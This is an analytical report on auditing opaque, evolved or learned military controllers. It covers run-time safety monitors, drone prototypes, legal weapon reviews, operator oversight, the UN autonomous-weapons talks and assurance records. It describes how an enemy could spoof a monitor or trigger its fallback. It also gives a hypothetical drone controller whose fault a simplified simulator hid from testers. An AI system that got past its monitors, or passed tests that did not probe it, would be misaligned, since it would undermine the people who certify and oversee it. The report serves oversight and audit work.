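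The pilot never crossed the altitude limits or the boundary. In one test he spent about 25 seconds trying to roll towards a boundary while the system held the aircraft parallel to it. In another he repeatedly tried to break several limits for ten minutes. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes, but the measured g-force sometimes exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g. Their model treated the aircraft's response to a command as a simple lag, but the real response was more complicated. A larger margin or a better model could have prevented this.

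The system also intervened earlier than necessary near the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against it. Stronger intervention would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less control.

A hostile pilot is a demanding test, because a monitor that contains one should also contain many faults in a learned controller. But a person can try only a few kinds of attack in five flights, and no learned controller flew in these tests. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a neural network under a similar monitor, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. Singletary is also chief executive of 3Laws, a company that develops this kind of safety technology.

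### Drones without a safety pilot

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme is developing drones to fly alongside crewed fighters, and plans to buy about 1,000, according to Flying (2026). The drones have no cockpit, so there is no pilot aboard to switch the software off.

General Atomics' prototype, the YFQ-42A, first flew on 27 August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed in October. The U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing* said that the YFQ-42A's flight would provide data for continuing evaluations of its airworthiness and autonomy. The Air Force had therefore cleared the prototype to fly as a test aircraft before finishing those evaluations.

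Different companies supply the aircraft and the "mission autonomy" software that directs what it does. In February 2026 General Atomics announced that the YFQ-42A had flown for more than four hours with software from Collins Aerospace (Army Recognition, *General Atomics YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Completes First Semi-Autonomous Mission*, 2026). The companies had connected the software to the aircraft's flight control system. An operator on the ground took part in the test, which used a setting that DefenseScoop calls "autonomy mode".

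Later that month the YFQ-44A used two companies' software on one flight. It took off and flew itself to a designated point, where Shield AI's software took over for a series of test tasks, according to ASDNews' *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril & Shield AI* (2026). Air Force Materiel Command reports that in June the Air Force awarded production contracts and set up a competition among six mission software suppliers.

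From these accounts, the Air Force appears to have been cautious with the mission software, activating it only in flight and for planned tasks. If the aircraft's own flight control system enforced the safety limits, changing suppliers would be much easier, because the Air Force would not have to verify the limits again for each new supplier. But outsiders cannot tell what has replaced the safety pilot, because the public accounts do not cover who signed the flight clearances, what evidence the signatories saw, whether an independent monitor can override the mission software, or how much of that software is learned.

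### Dangers a monitor cannot measure

Run-time assurance works only if the system can measure how close the danger is and has a safe action available. Flight limits and geographic boundaries meet both conditions. An aircraft can measure its height, speed, position and g-force, and it can usually climb, turn away or circle. A small rotor drone can also hover if it has enough power left.

An enemy can attack either condition. A boundary monitor that depends on satellite navigation will enforce the wrong boundary if the enemy falsifies the signal. An enemy who knows the fallback could trigger it, for example with a false height reading that makes a drone pull up in view of a missile battery. Hobbs and colleagues list a larger attack surface among the drawbacks of run-time assurance, and advise against using it where a simple controller would be enough.

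Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, note that engineers express safety rules in terms of objects and their relationships, while a machine has to infer these from uncertain sensor data. A collision monitor can allow for some uncertainty by adding metres to its margin, but a monitor that checks whether a target is lawful has no comparable margin to add between a combatant and a civilian.

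Engineers could train a second neural network to check the first one's targets. It might catch some mistakes, but it would not be a verified monitor, because it would be as opaque as the first. It could also make the same errors as the first, as the separately trained Go programs did.

Holding fire is not always a safe fallback. In the StarCraft study, the tank that held its fire to protect friendly soldiers left them to die. A missile already in flight may have no safe fallback if there are people everywhere it could still reach.

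A monitor can still enforce measurable conditions on an attack, such as blocking a weapon outside a permitted area, after a set time or without a person's authorisation. When the Air Force fired a missile from a YFQ-44A at a digital target in July 2026, it kept human oversight of the weapon's release. Software can confirm that a person authorised a release, but not whether that person had enough information or time to judge the target.

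## What human reviewers can and cannot establish

The person who authorises a weapon's release is the last of several people to review it. By then engineers should have examined the design, experts may have flown or fought against it, and lawyers should have decided whether the armed forces may use it. Each reviewer works from different evidence and loses something different when the design is opaque.

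### Engineers and expert opponents

An engineer who reviews a conventional design compares each part with what its designer meant it to do. If the programmer of the elevator limiter had typed 30 degrees instead of 10, a reviewer checking it against the requirement would notice. She can't check the numbers in an evolved controller this way, because nobody intended any particular number. But people wrote the fitness function, the simulator and the test plan, and she can review those without understanding the winning design. A careful reader of the simulator's code could have found the hidden 10-degree limit that made a dangerous controller look safe. Much of the useful engineering review therefore has to happen before the search starts.

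Whether a system is opaque also depends on who reviews it. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish systems that nobody could understand from systems that a particular reviewer can't understand in practice, because the reviewer lacks training or there are too many connections to follow. They also point out that developers may retrain a system every few weeks or months, replacing it before anyone has finished reviewing it. On the X-62A, the team could update an agent and fly it again within hours. If a system can rewrite its own program during a mission, investigators may never learn which code was running.

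Expert opponents judge behaviour, so opacity hinders them less at first. The test pilots who assessed the X-31's evolved manoeuvres didn't need to read the rules, and neither did the retired colonel who lost to ALPHA, though he had helped to develop it. But opacity leaves them little basis for judging fights that never took place. When a human opponent breaks off an attack early, an experienced pilot may guess that he is short of fuel and expect the same next time fuel runs low. An opaque controller might break off for a reason unlike anything in the pilot's experience, so the pilot could report that it happened but not predict when it would happen again. KataGo's weakness to the cyclic attack shows how much ordinary opponents can miss.

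### The legal review of a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires each member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) points out that such reviews are a legal obligation for many states, whatever the current talks on autonomous weapons produce. Each state reviews its own weapons, and Article 36 does not require it to publish the result.

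International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, mostly regulates what weapons do to people and property. It forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a military target, and weapons whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. A lawyer reviewing a weapon needs to know what it will hit, how often it will hit something else and under what conditions. A rocket whose engineers understand every part can fail the review if it might land anywhere within several kilometres of its target. A weapon whose design nobody can explain could in principle pass if tests had established its effects well enough.

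The UN's group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) has discussed rules along these lines. Its *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that later versions replaced, would have prohibited using such a weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. The draft also listed ways for commanders to limit those effects, by restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that the weapon can carry out by itself.

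Limits on a weapon's search area and ammunition reduce the harm its mistakes can do, even if nobody can explain its design. Suppose a drone hunts military trucks and mistakes one civilian lorry in 200 for a target. If 40 civilian lorries pass through its search area and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 18 percent. In a smaller area with four lorries, it is 2 percent. If the drone carries a single missile, it can't make more than one wrong strike, whatever its network does.

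But the 2 percent depends on an error rate measured in tests. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model that trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. If the drone's error rate there is one in ten, the chance of at least one mistake among four lorries is 34 percent. The lawyer who approved the drone based on the 2 percent could not have predicted the higher error rate from the design.

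Knowing how a weapon works therefore helps the legal review indirectly, as evidence of the weapon's effects. If engineers know that a missile homes in on heat, they can warn the lawyer that it may turn towards a burning lorry, even if nobody has tested it near one. They can't give such warnings about a weapon they can't explain, so the lawyer has to rely on the tests having covered a wide enough range of situations.

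Changes to the weapon are also hard to review. The 2025 draft called for a review of any modification that significantly changes how the weapon selects targets or what effects it is expected to have. A lawyer can ask which functions were touched by a change to hand-written software, but not by a new run of an evolutionary search. The safe course is therefore to treat each new version as a significant modification and test it again, which would be very hard for a team that updates its software every few hours.

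Under the draft, states were also to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention. ALPHA adjusts its own firing range during a simulated mission. A lawyer reviewing a real weapon that did this would have to decide whether firing range counts as a mission parameter and, if so, how large a change would be significant.

### The operator who approves an output

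The operator usually sees the least. She may have one recommendation, some sensor data and a few seconds. That is enough only if she can check the output without knowing how the system produced it.

Wood and Rebera describe a security service that uses an opaque program to flag possible threats on camera. When the program flags an unarmed man, an officer looks at the footage, sees that he isn't carrying a weapon, and takes no action against him. The officer can catch the mistake without knowing why the program made it. If the same program selects targets for an autonomous weapon beyond its operator's radio range, nobody can check the footage for such mistakes.

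In some intermediate cases, a person must approve the strike but has no evidence apart from the system's output. An operator who sees only a map symbol marked "hostile, 94 percent" can't check that classification. Her approval records who authorized the strike but adds very little information about the target.

Wood and Rebera explain why a human who must approve each step, or who supervises and can intervene, may still lack real control. The person may not understand the system or its effects, may be unable to follow every step, or may be too slow. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is another reason. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list a military version, in which commanders defer to faulty planning advice from an AI system.

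Even a diligent operator can come to defer in this way. Suppose she receives 240 recommendations in an eight-hour shift and one in 100 is wrong. She has two minutes for each, and only two or three will be wrong. If she approves everything, she will be right 99 percent of the time, and most of her checks will find no error, so checking will seem a waste of effort. Wood and Rebera suggest treating judgement as a finite resource, which in this case would mean sending her fewer recommendations and choosing the ones where her judgement can make a difference.

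Her supervisors can also measure how well she checks. Airport security services insert pictures of fake weapons into X-ray scans and count how many the screeners catch. A military unit could insert recommendations it knows are wrong into an exercise and count how many the operators reject. The result would be much better evidence of human control than a rule requiring somebody to press a button.

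### Whether explanations help

If operators can't see how a system works, engineers can try to make it produce explanations of its behaviour. DARPA funded an explainable-AI programme to do this from 2017 to 2021. David Gunning, who managed it, wrote with colleagues in 2019 that the purpose of an explainable system is to make its behaviour "more intelligible to humans by providing explanations". Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, quotes this definition and describes the hope that such explanations can be a functional substitute for transparency, which large learned systems may never have.

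An explanation may not describe what the system did. Engineers often produce explanations afterwards, by fitting a second, simpler program to the outputs of the opaque one. Suppose that in such a program, pulling the stick fully back produces a large elevator command, and that the program matches the elevator controller in 98 of 100 flight conditions. The two conditions it doesn't match may be the only two in which the controller gives a wrong command, and then the explanation would not help a reviewer understand those errors. Even a readable design can have this problem, as with the one-rule explanation of the fuzzy elevator controller. Wood cites several researchers for the point that systems with explanations can be just as opaque in practice as systems without them.

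The other difficulty is how people use explanations. Wood worries that they could give an operator a false sense of security and weaken her own sense that something is wrong. He also argues that a system without explanations may earn more trust than one whose explanations are sometimes wrong, because its users know they have to judge for themselves. Yet he accepts that explanations could help someone who already knows the system well. He concludes that only thorough research on real teams, with and without explanations, can settle whether explanations help.

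The results of such research are easy to misread. Take an invented trial in which operators review 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, of 90 | 81 | 88 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected, of 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 87 | 91 |

The explanations made the operators more willing to accept all recommendations, right or wrong. Overall accuracy rose because most recommendations were right, but the number of wrong ones the operators accepted also rose, from four to seven. If the recommendations are targets, this is a worse result. A useful study has to report the wrong outputs separately and should put participants under time pressure similar to that of combat. It could also give some participants explanations taken at random from other cases. If they become just as willing to accept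 the recommendations, the explanations are reassuring them almost regardless of content.

### Whether anyone can use an opaque weapon responsibly

Some critics hold that opacity rules out responsible use, because a responsible user takes precautions against the ways a weapon could go wrong. Wood and Rebera, who try to answer this worry, describe it as the concern that users of an opaque weapon may not know what mistakes could occur, or why, so even careful users may be unable to set limits that would prevent those mistakes.

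Simmons-Edler and colleagues give technical reasons for the worry, although they propose special regulation rather than a complete ban. A learned system's performance may fall rapidly when conditions change in ways that a person would think irrelevant. If engineers keep tuning a system for one setting, it can get worse in others. A weapon trained on many kinds of terrain but validated only in temperate parts of Europe might do badly in the tropics. Such failures can be hard to detect because nobody can confidently interpret or audit the basis of the system's decisions.

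This argument is overstated, because users can set some limits without knowing what might go wrong, as with the drone that searches a small area and carries one missile. Such limits reduce the harm, but they don't make the strikes inside the area lawful, and a weapon with very tight limits may be of little military use.

The usual argument for accepting a design nobody can explain is that people already rely on other things they can't explain. Doctors have prescribed lithium for decades without a settled account of how it steadies mood, because trials and long experience show what it does and at what dose. This supports using test evidence for weapons, but lithium doesn't face an opponent that adapts to it. Antibiotics are a closer comparison because bacteria evolve resistance, so an antibiotic with an excellent record can stop working. An enemy can adapt to a weapon deliberately, and much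 faster than bacteria adapt to a drug.

Wood develops the answer furthest, comparing opaque systems to working animals instead of drugs. He wants soldiers to think of themselves as handlers of these systems rather than users, much as a soldier handles a combat assault dog. Nobody can see into the dog's mind, just as nobody can see into another person's, and the dog sometimes disobeys, but armies trust trained dogs with dangerous work. Wood thinks this trust comes more from familiarity than from knowledge. A pet's owner may trust it more than an animal psychologist would, though the psychologist knows far more about why animals behave as they do.

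A handler would work with a system from its training onwards, learning what data it trained on and what mistakes it made, and trying to trick or break it. In the field, the handler would decide whether to use the system, could refuse if the risk to civilians was too high, and would answer for the outcome. Afterwards, the handler would help technicians find out what had gone wrong. Much of this is possible for an evolved design. A handler could study the fitness function and the simulator, and watch failed candidates as well as the winner.

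Wood describes several limits to the comparison with dogs. Networked weapons can share a fault, so a mistake that would be confined to one dog could spread through a whole fleet. Dogs make mistakes out of fear or frenzy, while an AI system may fail because of a programming error, poisoned training data or enemy jamming, so handlers need to watch for different signs. People can also grow too attached to machines. Wood quotes a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot, even though robots are used partly because they are expendable.

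People who work with evolved or learned designs may also be less able than dog handlers to rely on past experience. A handler who has worked with several Labradors knows a good deal about the next one, because they share a body, instincts and a long history with people. Controllers from the same evolutionary algorithm need not resemble one another, so if the Air Force replaces one with a better one, its operators may have to learn how the system behaves from scratch, even though it looks the same. Dogs also tend to show that they are nervous before they bite, whereas one evolved circuit stopped oscillating without warning when somebody unplugged a soldering iron.

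The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Wood says that using a "fundamentally or egregiously unpredictable" weapon would be impermissible, and that a handler can't be sure how a system will behave in a new environment. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots wants users to have something similar to a handler's understanding. Its *Statement on Box V* (2026) calls users' "functional understanding" a key component of meaningful human control and welcomes measures to improve it. In the draft under discussion, those measures were understandable interfaces, instructions and training, none of which requires explaining the system's weights. The two sides disagree mainly about how far familiarity and test results apply to untried conditions, which are common in combat.

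Wood's proposal depends on handlers being able to predict which situations will cause mistakes, and this can be tested. Trainers could show a handler 200 new scenarios, ask her to pick the 20 most likely to cause trouble, and then run the system on all of them. If the system failed in 10, a random choice of 20 would include one failure on average. A handler who picked eight of the 10 would show real knowledge of the system. If she picked only one, she would have done no better than chance, and her confidence would be unjustified however long she had worked with the system. Wood relies on argument and analogy and reports no such test.

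Wood and Rebera base their argument more on character than on familiarity. They say that an experienced soldier with good judgement notices things that no rulebook covers, such as a reason not to attack a person who is a lawful target. This is a strong argument for leaving the decision to attack with people, but it helps an auditor less, since Wood and Rebera acknowledge that many of the traits they value can't be quantified. Good judgement also requires information, and an operator who sees only a map symbol, unlike the officer with the camera footage, has too little to do anything but refuse.

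### Where the international talks stand

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. During the expert group's last three-year mandate, which ended in September 2026, the wording on predictability and explanation came, went and came back before it went again:

| Version | Wording on predictability and explanation |
|---|---|
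| An earlier draft | Effects should be adequately "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for using the weapon |
| December 2025 draft | Those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, and users understand the weapon's capabilities and limitations |
| July 2026 draft | The weapon's operation and functioning must meet requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability |
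| Final report, September 2026 | No reference to any of the four; people must be able to understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects |

The earlier wording required a weapon's effects to be explainable, which a well-tested opaque weapon might achieve. The July draft applied the requirement to the weapon's operation and functioning, which is much closer to requiring an explanation of how it works. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted to keep this requirement. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that the four requirements, together with a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, implement the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks.

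UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft dated 3 September, the day before the session was due to end. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final report has no references to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, or to design and development. The organisation, which campaigns for a treaty, blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. Austria's delegate made a similar complaint without naming anyone, saying that a few delegations demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

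The group's chairman, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, told the same meeting that the report's measures for reducing risk are based on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. This requirement is roughly what a legal review needs, and it doesn't include explaining how the weapon works internally. Governments also disagree about how far the report's other terms commit them. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye says that "control" and "human judgment" set no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control.

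The review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave government experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The month before, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations. But the convention works by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains. In response to the outcome, the ICRC again urged states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I still requires each state party to review new weapons, but until states agree on binding rules, each decides for itself how much testing makes an opaque weapon predictable enough.

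## Records and arguments that make an audit possible

An auditor can check a great deal about an opaque weapon without explaining its design, because many of her questions are about what people did, and she can answer those from good records. But many search programs save only the winning design, so the engineers must arrange to keep the rest.

### What a search should leave behind

| Record | Question it helps an auditor answer |
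|---|---|
| Fitness function, with dated revisions | What did the search reward, and when did that change? |
| Simulator version | Which physical effects could the search and the tests take into account? |
| Random seeds | Does running the search again produce the same controller? |
| Training scenarios | Which conditions shaped the design? |
| Rejected candidates | When did a behaviour first appear, and how many designs failed before one passed? |
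| Exact deployed version | Did the aircraft carry the file that people had tested and approved? |
| Test results | Which conditions did the testers try, and what happened? |
| Known failures | Did anyone know about the fault before the accident? |
| Approvals | Who accepted the risk, for what use and on what evidence? |

A random seed is the number from which a program generates all its "random" choices. With the same seed, software and type of computer, a simulated search should run the same way again. A search on a physical chip, like Thompson's, will not, because the measurements vary slightly each time. *Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (López-Ibáñez, Branke and Paquete, 2021) distinguishes repeating an experiment with its original seeds from repeating it with new ones. An auditor can rerun a search with the original seeds to check whether the records belong to the deployed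 controller, and with new seeds to check whether its good score was partly luck.

Keeping every candidate takes little storage if the candidates are small. Half a million controllers of 10 kilobytes each take up 5 gigabytes. Storing half a million copies of a network with 100 million weights would take about 200 terabytes, so engineers might save every thousandth copy and rely on the seeds to regenerate the others.

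Researchers in evolutionary computation rarely publish records this complete. *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (Da Ros, Začiragić and colleagues, 2026) checked 168 papers published between 2016 and 2025 in one track of the Genetic and Evolutionary Computation Conference. Only three provided enough material for someone to attempt a full reproduction without contacting the authors. Random seeds were among the least reported items, and 11 papers gave links that no longer worked. These figures are weak evidence about defence companies, because a contractor who expects an accident inquiry has more reason to keep records than an academic does. But they suggest that good records will not appear unless somebody requires them.

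### An audit of a drone that flew on

In a hypothetical case, a reconnaissance drone has an evolved controller that handles radio jamming. The drone should turn for home after 20 seconds without a valid message from its operator. On one patrol, an enemy jams the link for four minutes, and the drone keeps flying straight and crosses a border. It later lands safely with its log intact.

The auditor first computes a hash of the drone's controller file. A hash is a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. This hash matches the approved file's hash, so the drone was not carrying outdated or altered software.

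She then feeds the logged inputs to a copy of the controller on the same type of computer. The copy issues the same commands as the drone's controller, so the controller ordered the straight flight and a stuck rudder did not cause it. If the controller has a memory, the replay has to start with the inputs from when the drone was switched on, because earlier inputs may affect later decisions. If the controller chooses actions at random, as the Naval Research Laboratory's missile-evasion rules did in 1990, the log must also contain the random numbers it used.

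Next she compares the incident with the tests. The log shows that throughout the incident the jammer repeatedly transmitted for two seconds and then paused for one. The pauses were too short for the radio to re-establish its encrypted link. Of the 3,000 test scenarios, 400 have the label "pulsed jamming", and the drone turned for home in every one. But the simulator's change history shows that version 4, which the testers used for every scenario, replaced pulses with steady noise of the same average power to save computing time, so nobody had tested the controller against pauses. An auditor who looked only at the labels would wrongly conclude that the testers had covered this condition.

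The engineers had switched the search from version 3 of the simulator to version 4 at generation 200. The auditor replays the incident through the winner's saved ancestors, much as Thompson and Layzell went back to the first ancestor of their circuit that responded to frequency. The ancestors up to generation 207 order the turn for home, and those from generation 208 onwards do not. The timing suggests that the new simulator version caused the change, but it could be a coincidence. To check, she restarts the search from the saved population of generation 200, ten times with each version, using new seeds. Seven of the ten winners from version 4 fly on, compared with one of the ten from version 3. If the version made no difference, a gap at least this large in that direction would occur only about 1 percent of the time.

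Finally, she edits the log. When she fills the pauses with noise, the controller turns for home after 20 seconds. It does the same when she shortens the pauses to 0.3 seconds, but flies on when they last half a second or longer. The logged inputs describe a straight flight, so they stop being valid once the controller orders anything else, but she only needs to know whether it orders the turn.

She now has good evidence that the approved controller ordered the flight, that pauses in the jamming triggered the fault, and that the change of simulator made the fault more likely and hid it from the testers. She does not know how the controller's numbers produce the fault. She may guess that half a second of clear signal resets something that works like a timer, but no part of the controller is labelled as a timer, and a flicker in satellite reception might reset it too. Her report should list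 the mechanism as unknown. If it gave the timer as the cause, engineers might correct only that and leave another trigger in place.

### The crash of a YFQ-42A

This last step can be much easier when the software calculates quantities that engineers recognise. On 6 April 2026, for example, a YFQ-42A, one of the US Air Force's prototype combat drones, crashed shortly after takeoff from the California airport of its manufacturer, General Atomics. The Air Force and the company investigated together, and test flights resumed in May (Defense One, 2026). According to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), the review traced the crash to the autopilot's miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software, and "technical authorities" endorsed the changes before the aircraft flew again. The company's president blamed a newly designed,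 high-performance autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026).

General Atomics does not say that the autopilot was learned or evolved. Investigators can compare a calculated weight with the true one and correct the calculation. But an evolved autopilot might fly well at many weights without containing any number that represents weight. Investigators could show that it crashed at certain loads, but they might find no wrong figure to correct. The company's statement includes neither the flight data nor the tests behind the new approval, so outsiders cannot check the finding.

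### Setting out the argument

An auditor also needs an assurance case, because records alone do not show why anyone thought a system was safe. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the US Department of Defense and two research organisations, defines an assurance case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim is true. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) divides the argument for a neural network in an automated parking system into three parts, on its data, its design and training, and its testing. The same division works for the drone, where the main claim is that the drone turns for home 20 seconds after jamming breaks the link.

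| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The scenarios represent the jamming the drone will meet | Recordings of real jammers, compared with the scenario list |
| The search rewarded turning for home, and the deployed file is its winner | Fitness function, search log and matching hashes |
| The controller turns for home in tests | 3,000 simulated flights without a failure |

Laying out the argument like this lets a critic say exactly where it fails. Safety engineers call a reason to doubt part of an assurance case a defeater. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) classifies such reasons and applies the classification to a system that decides whether small drones may fly. In the jamming case, the missing pauses defeat the first supporting claim but not the second. They also weaken the third, because 400 of the flights did not test what they were labeled as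 testing.

An assurance case can be well organized and still rest on weak evidence, especially when its writers want approval. Kapusta and colleagues do not set an acceptable level of risk or performance, so developers have to establish the criteria that the people concerned use to express their confidence. An auditor should therefore check who agreed to those criteria and when.

### Evidence from the same simulator

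Suppose the drone's developers add to the 3,000 test flights a search for failures and a formal proof that uses the simulator's model of the radio link. The file now contains results from three methods, perhaps from three teams. If each method missed a serious fault 10 percent of the time, and the misses were independent, all three would miss it only once in 1,000 cases.

But all three depend on version 4 of the simulator. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that this version hides the fault completely. The probability that all three methods miss it is then

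0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.051

or about 51 times higher than it looked. More evidence from version 4 can never bring it below 5 percent.

López-Ibáñez and colleagues point out that reusing the original code and data lets others repeat an experiment exactly, but can also repeat the original mistakes. They add that researchers look harder for errors when their new method does badly than when it does well, so errors that improve the results tend to survive. In one case they cite, a bug in an implementation of an algorithm spread to many other software packages and may have affected hundreds of papers.

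Auditors can guard against this by recording the simulator version beside each piece of evidence and identifying which results depend on that version being correct. For the drone, a few flights against a real jammer would help, as would a simulator from a separate team, unless that team had simplified the jamming in the same way.

### What an update does to old evidence

After the audit, the drone's engineers restore the pulses in version 5 of the simulator and evolve a new controller. A new run can change every number in the controller, so the new one may behave differently even in situations unrelated to jamming. Retraining a network carries the same risk.

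| Evidence about the old drone | Value after the update |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and requirements | Still valid if the drone's use has not changed |
| Recordings of jammers | Still valid until the enemy changes its equipment |
| Proof of a separate run-time monitor | Still valid if the monitor and the aircraft have not changed |
| Tests and proofs of the controller | Apply only to the old version |
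| Operators' experience of its behaviour | An uncertain guide |

An update can improve a controller's total score and still introduce new failures, so the total alone does not show that the update is an improvement. Suppose the old controller fails in 12 of 1,000 scenarios and the new one fails in eight. If they both fail in only two of the same scenarios, the update has introduced six new failures. Operators who had learned to avoid the old 12 would have no warning of the new six. The engineers should compare the versions scenario by scenario, and the approval should name one exact file.

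Zheng and colleagues suggest that engineers may need to recheck only the updated component if it still keeps its "interface contract", the agreed terms that other components rely on. Changes to the boundaries between components may invalidate several later claims. For an evolved controller, the contract would have to cover behaviour as well as signal format. The new drone controller could accept the same inputs and send the same kinds of command, yet turn for home after 40 seconds instead of 20.

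### Proposals for continuous assurance

Military software may change much faster than anyone can repeat a full approval. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, gives the example of a system certified in 2025 that will need to run AI models trained on data from 2040. It calls for fresh evidence after every update or retraining run, but proposes "incremental certification", in which reviewers re-examine only the arguments that a change affects. This would save less work for an evolved controller than for ordinary software, because any change to the controller affects every argument about its behaviour.

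*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes how software could keep an assurance case up to date. Engineers would link each claim to its evidence, to any assumption that a monitor should check in service, and to an estimate of what new evidence would cost. If a monitor found that an assumption no longer held, the software would reopen the claim. After an update, it would sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and engineers would decide what to renew first based on cost and importance to safety. For the drone, a monitor checking the assumption "jamming is steady" could have reopened the first supporting claim within seconds, but only if somebody had already noticed that the tests depended on that assumption and written it down.

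Kapusta and colleagues propose a broader, less automatic plan. Developers would treat retraining as a modification that needs review, verify that each deployed system has the right configuration, and reassess it at regular intervals and after major changes. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) proposes an "Assurance Profile", similar to a nutrition label, for learned systems whose failure would do little harm.

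Few of these ideas have been tried on a real system. Abeywickrama and colleagues built only the part that works before deployment, and demonstrated it on a model of a robot that patrols a nuclear store. Their program rewrites part of the argument whenever certain formal checks give new results. Engineers still add the links for monitoring by hand, and the team leaves learned components for future work. Kapusta and colleagues report no trial of their framework. Fortiss has a tool that produces a timestamped assurance record after each patch, but has validated it only in civilian settings. The institute also offers to be a partner in the military work it recommends.

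Older research dealt more directly with aircraft. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) reports work with industry on an aviation platform that used a neural network. During operation, the software calculated a level of confidence in stated properties to inform the safety observers. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023), funded by DARPA, applied similar measures to an unmanned aircraft taxiing autonomously. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) also used autonomous taxiing to show how engineers could revise a risk assessment using measured safety performance. None of this work involved an evolved controller or an enemy.

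### When the records are missing or out of reach

Some of the records will be secret. The recordings of enemy jammers that support the first claim about the drone could reveal how the armed forces collected them, so only an auditor with the right clearance could examine them. Developers can at least deposit a hash of each classified file with an independent body when they create the file. A cleared auditor can later use the hash to confirm that nobody has altered the file, and the independent body never has to see the file itself. Sofia and colleagues say that tracking classified software components through a supply chain is still an unsolved engineering problem.

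Suppliers may also refuse to hand over a model or its search history. An auditor could ask the supplier to run the replay, but would then have to trust the company under investigation. The supplier could instead provide a sealed computer that accepts inputs and returns commands. The auditor could use it to run replays and test edited inputs, but tracing ancestors or restarting the search would require further access, which depends on the contract.

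Several suppliers may have to cooperate in an audit. Taylor's *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* describes a YFQ-42A flight with software from Collins Aerospace. It reports that an operator sent mission-level commands from the ground and that the software exchanged data with the aircraft's own systems through a common government architecture. After an accident on such a flight, an auditor would want the operator's commands, the software versions from both Collins and the aircraft's maker, and a record of the data their systems exchanged, all timestamped by synchronised clocks.

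The most damaging omission from a log is the controller's inputs. A log of outputs alone would show that the jammed drone flew straight on for four minutes, but the auditor could not replay the decision or discover the pauses. Saving the inputs is easy for a controller that reads 20 four-byte numbers ten times a second, which comes to about 3 megabytes an hour. A controller that uses a one-megapixel colour camera at 30 frames a second receives over 300 gigabytes an hour. Engineers can compress the video, but most video compression alters the pixels, so a replay may no longer reproduce the original decision. They could instead keep the exact images from only the last few minutes. The drone would have to store them on board, since jamming can also block their transmission, and the log would be lost if the enemy shot the drone down.

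## How defence ministries buy and test opaque systems

An auditor can examine a fitness function or a simulator only if somebody has obtained it from the supplier, so audits depend on the rules that defence ministries follow when they buy and test weapons. Of the two most detailed US rules, one covers weapons with autonomous functions and the other covers operational tests of systems that use AI. Neither mentions evolved designs, but an evolved controller can fall under either, depending on what it does.

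The test rule defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives people have set. This definition covers an evolved program that flies a combat drone, but not an evolved antenna, which does none of these things. Testers can measure the antenna like any other.

### Directive 3000.09

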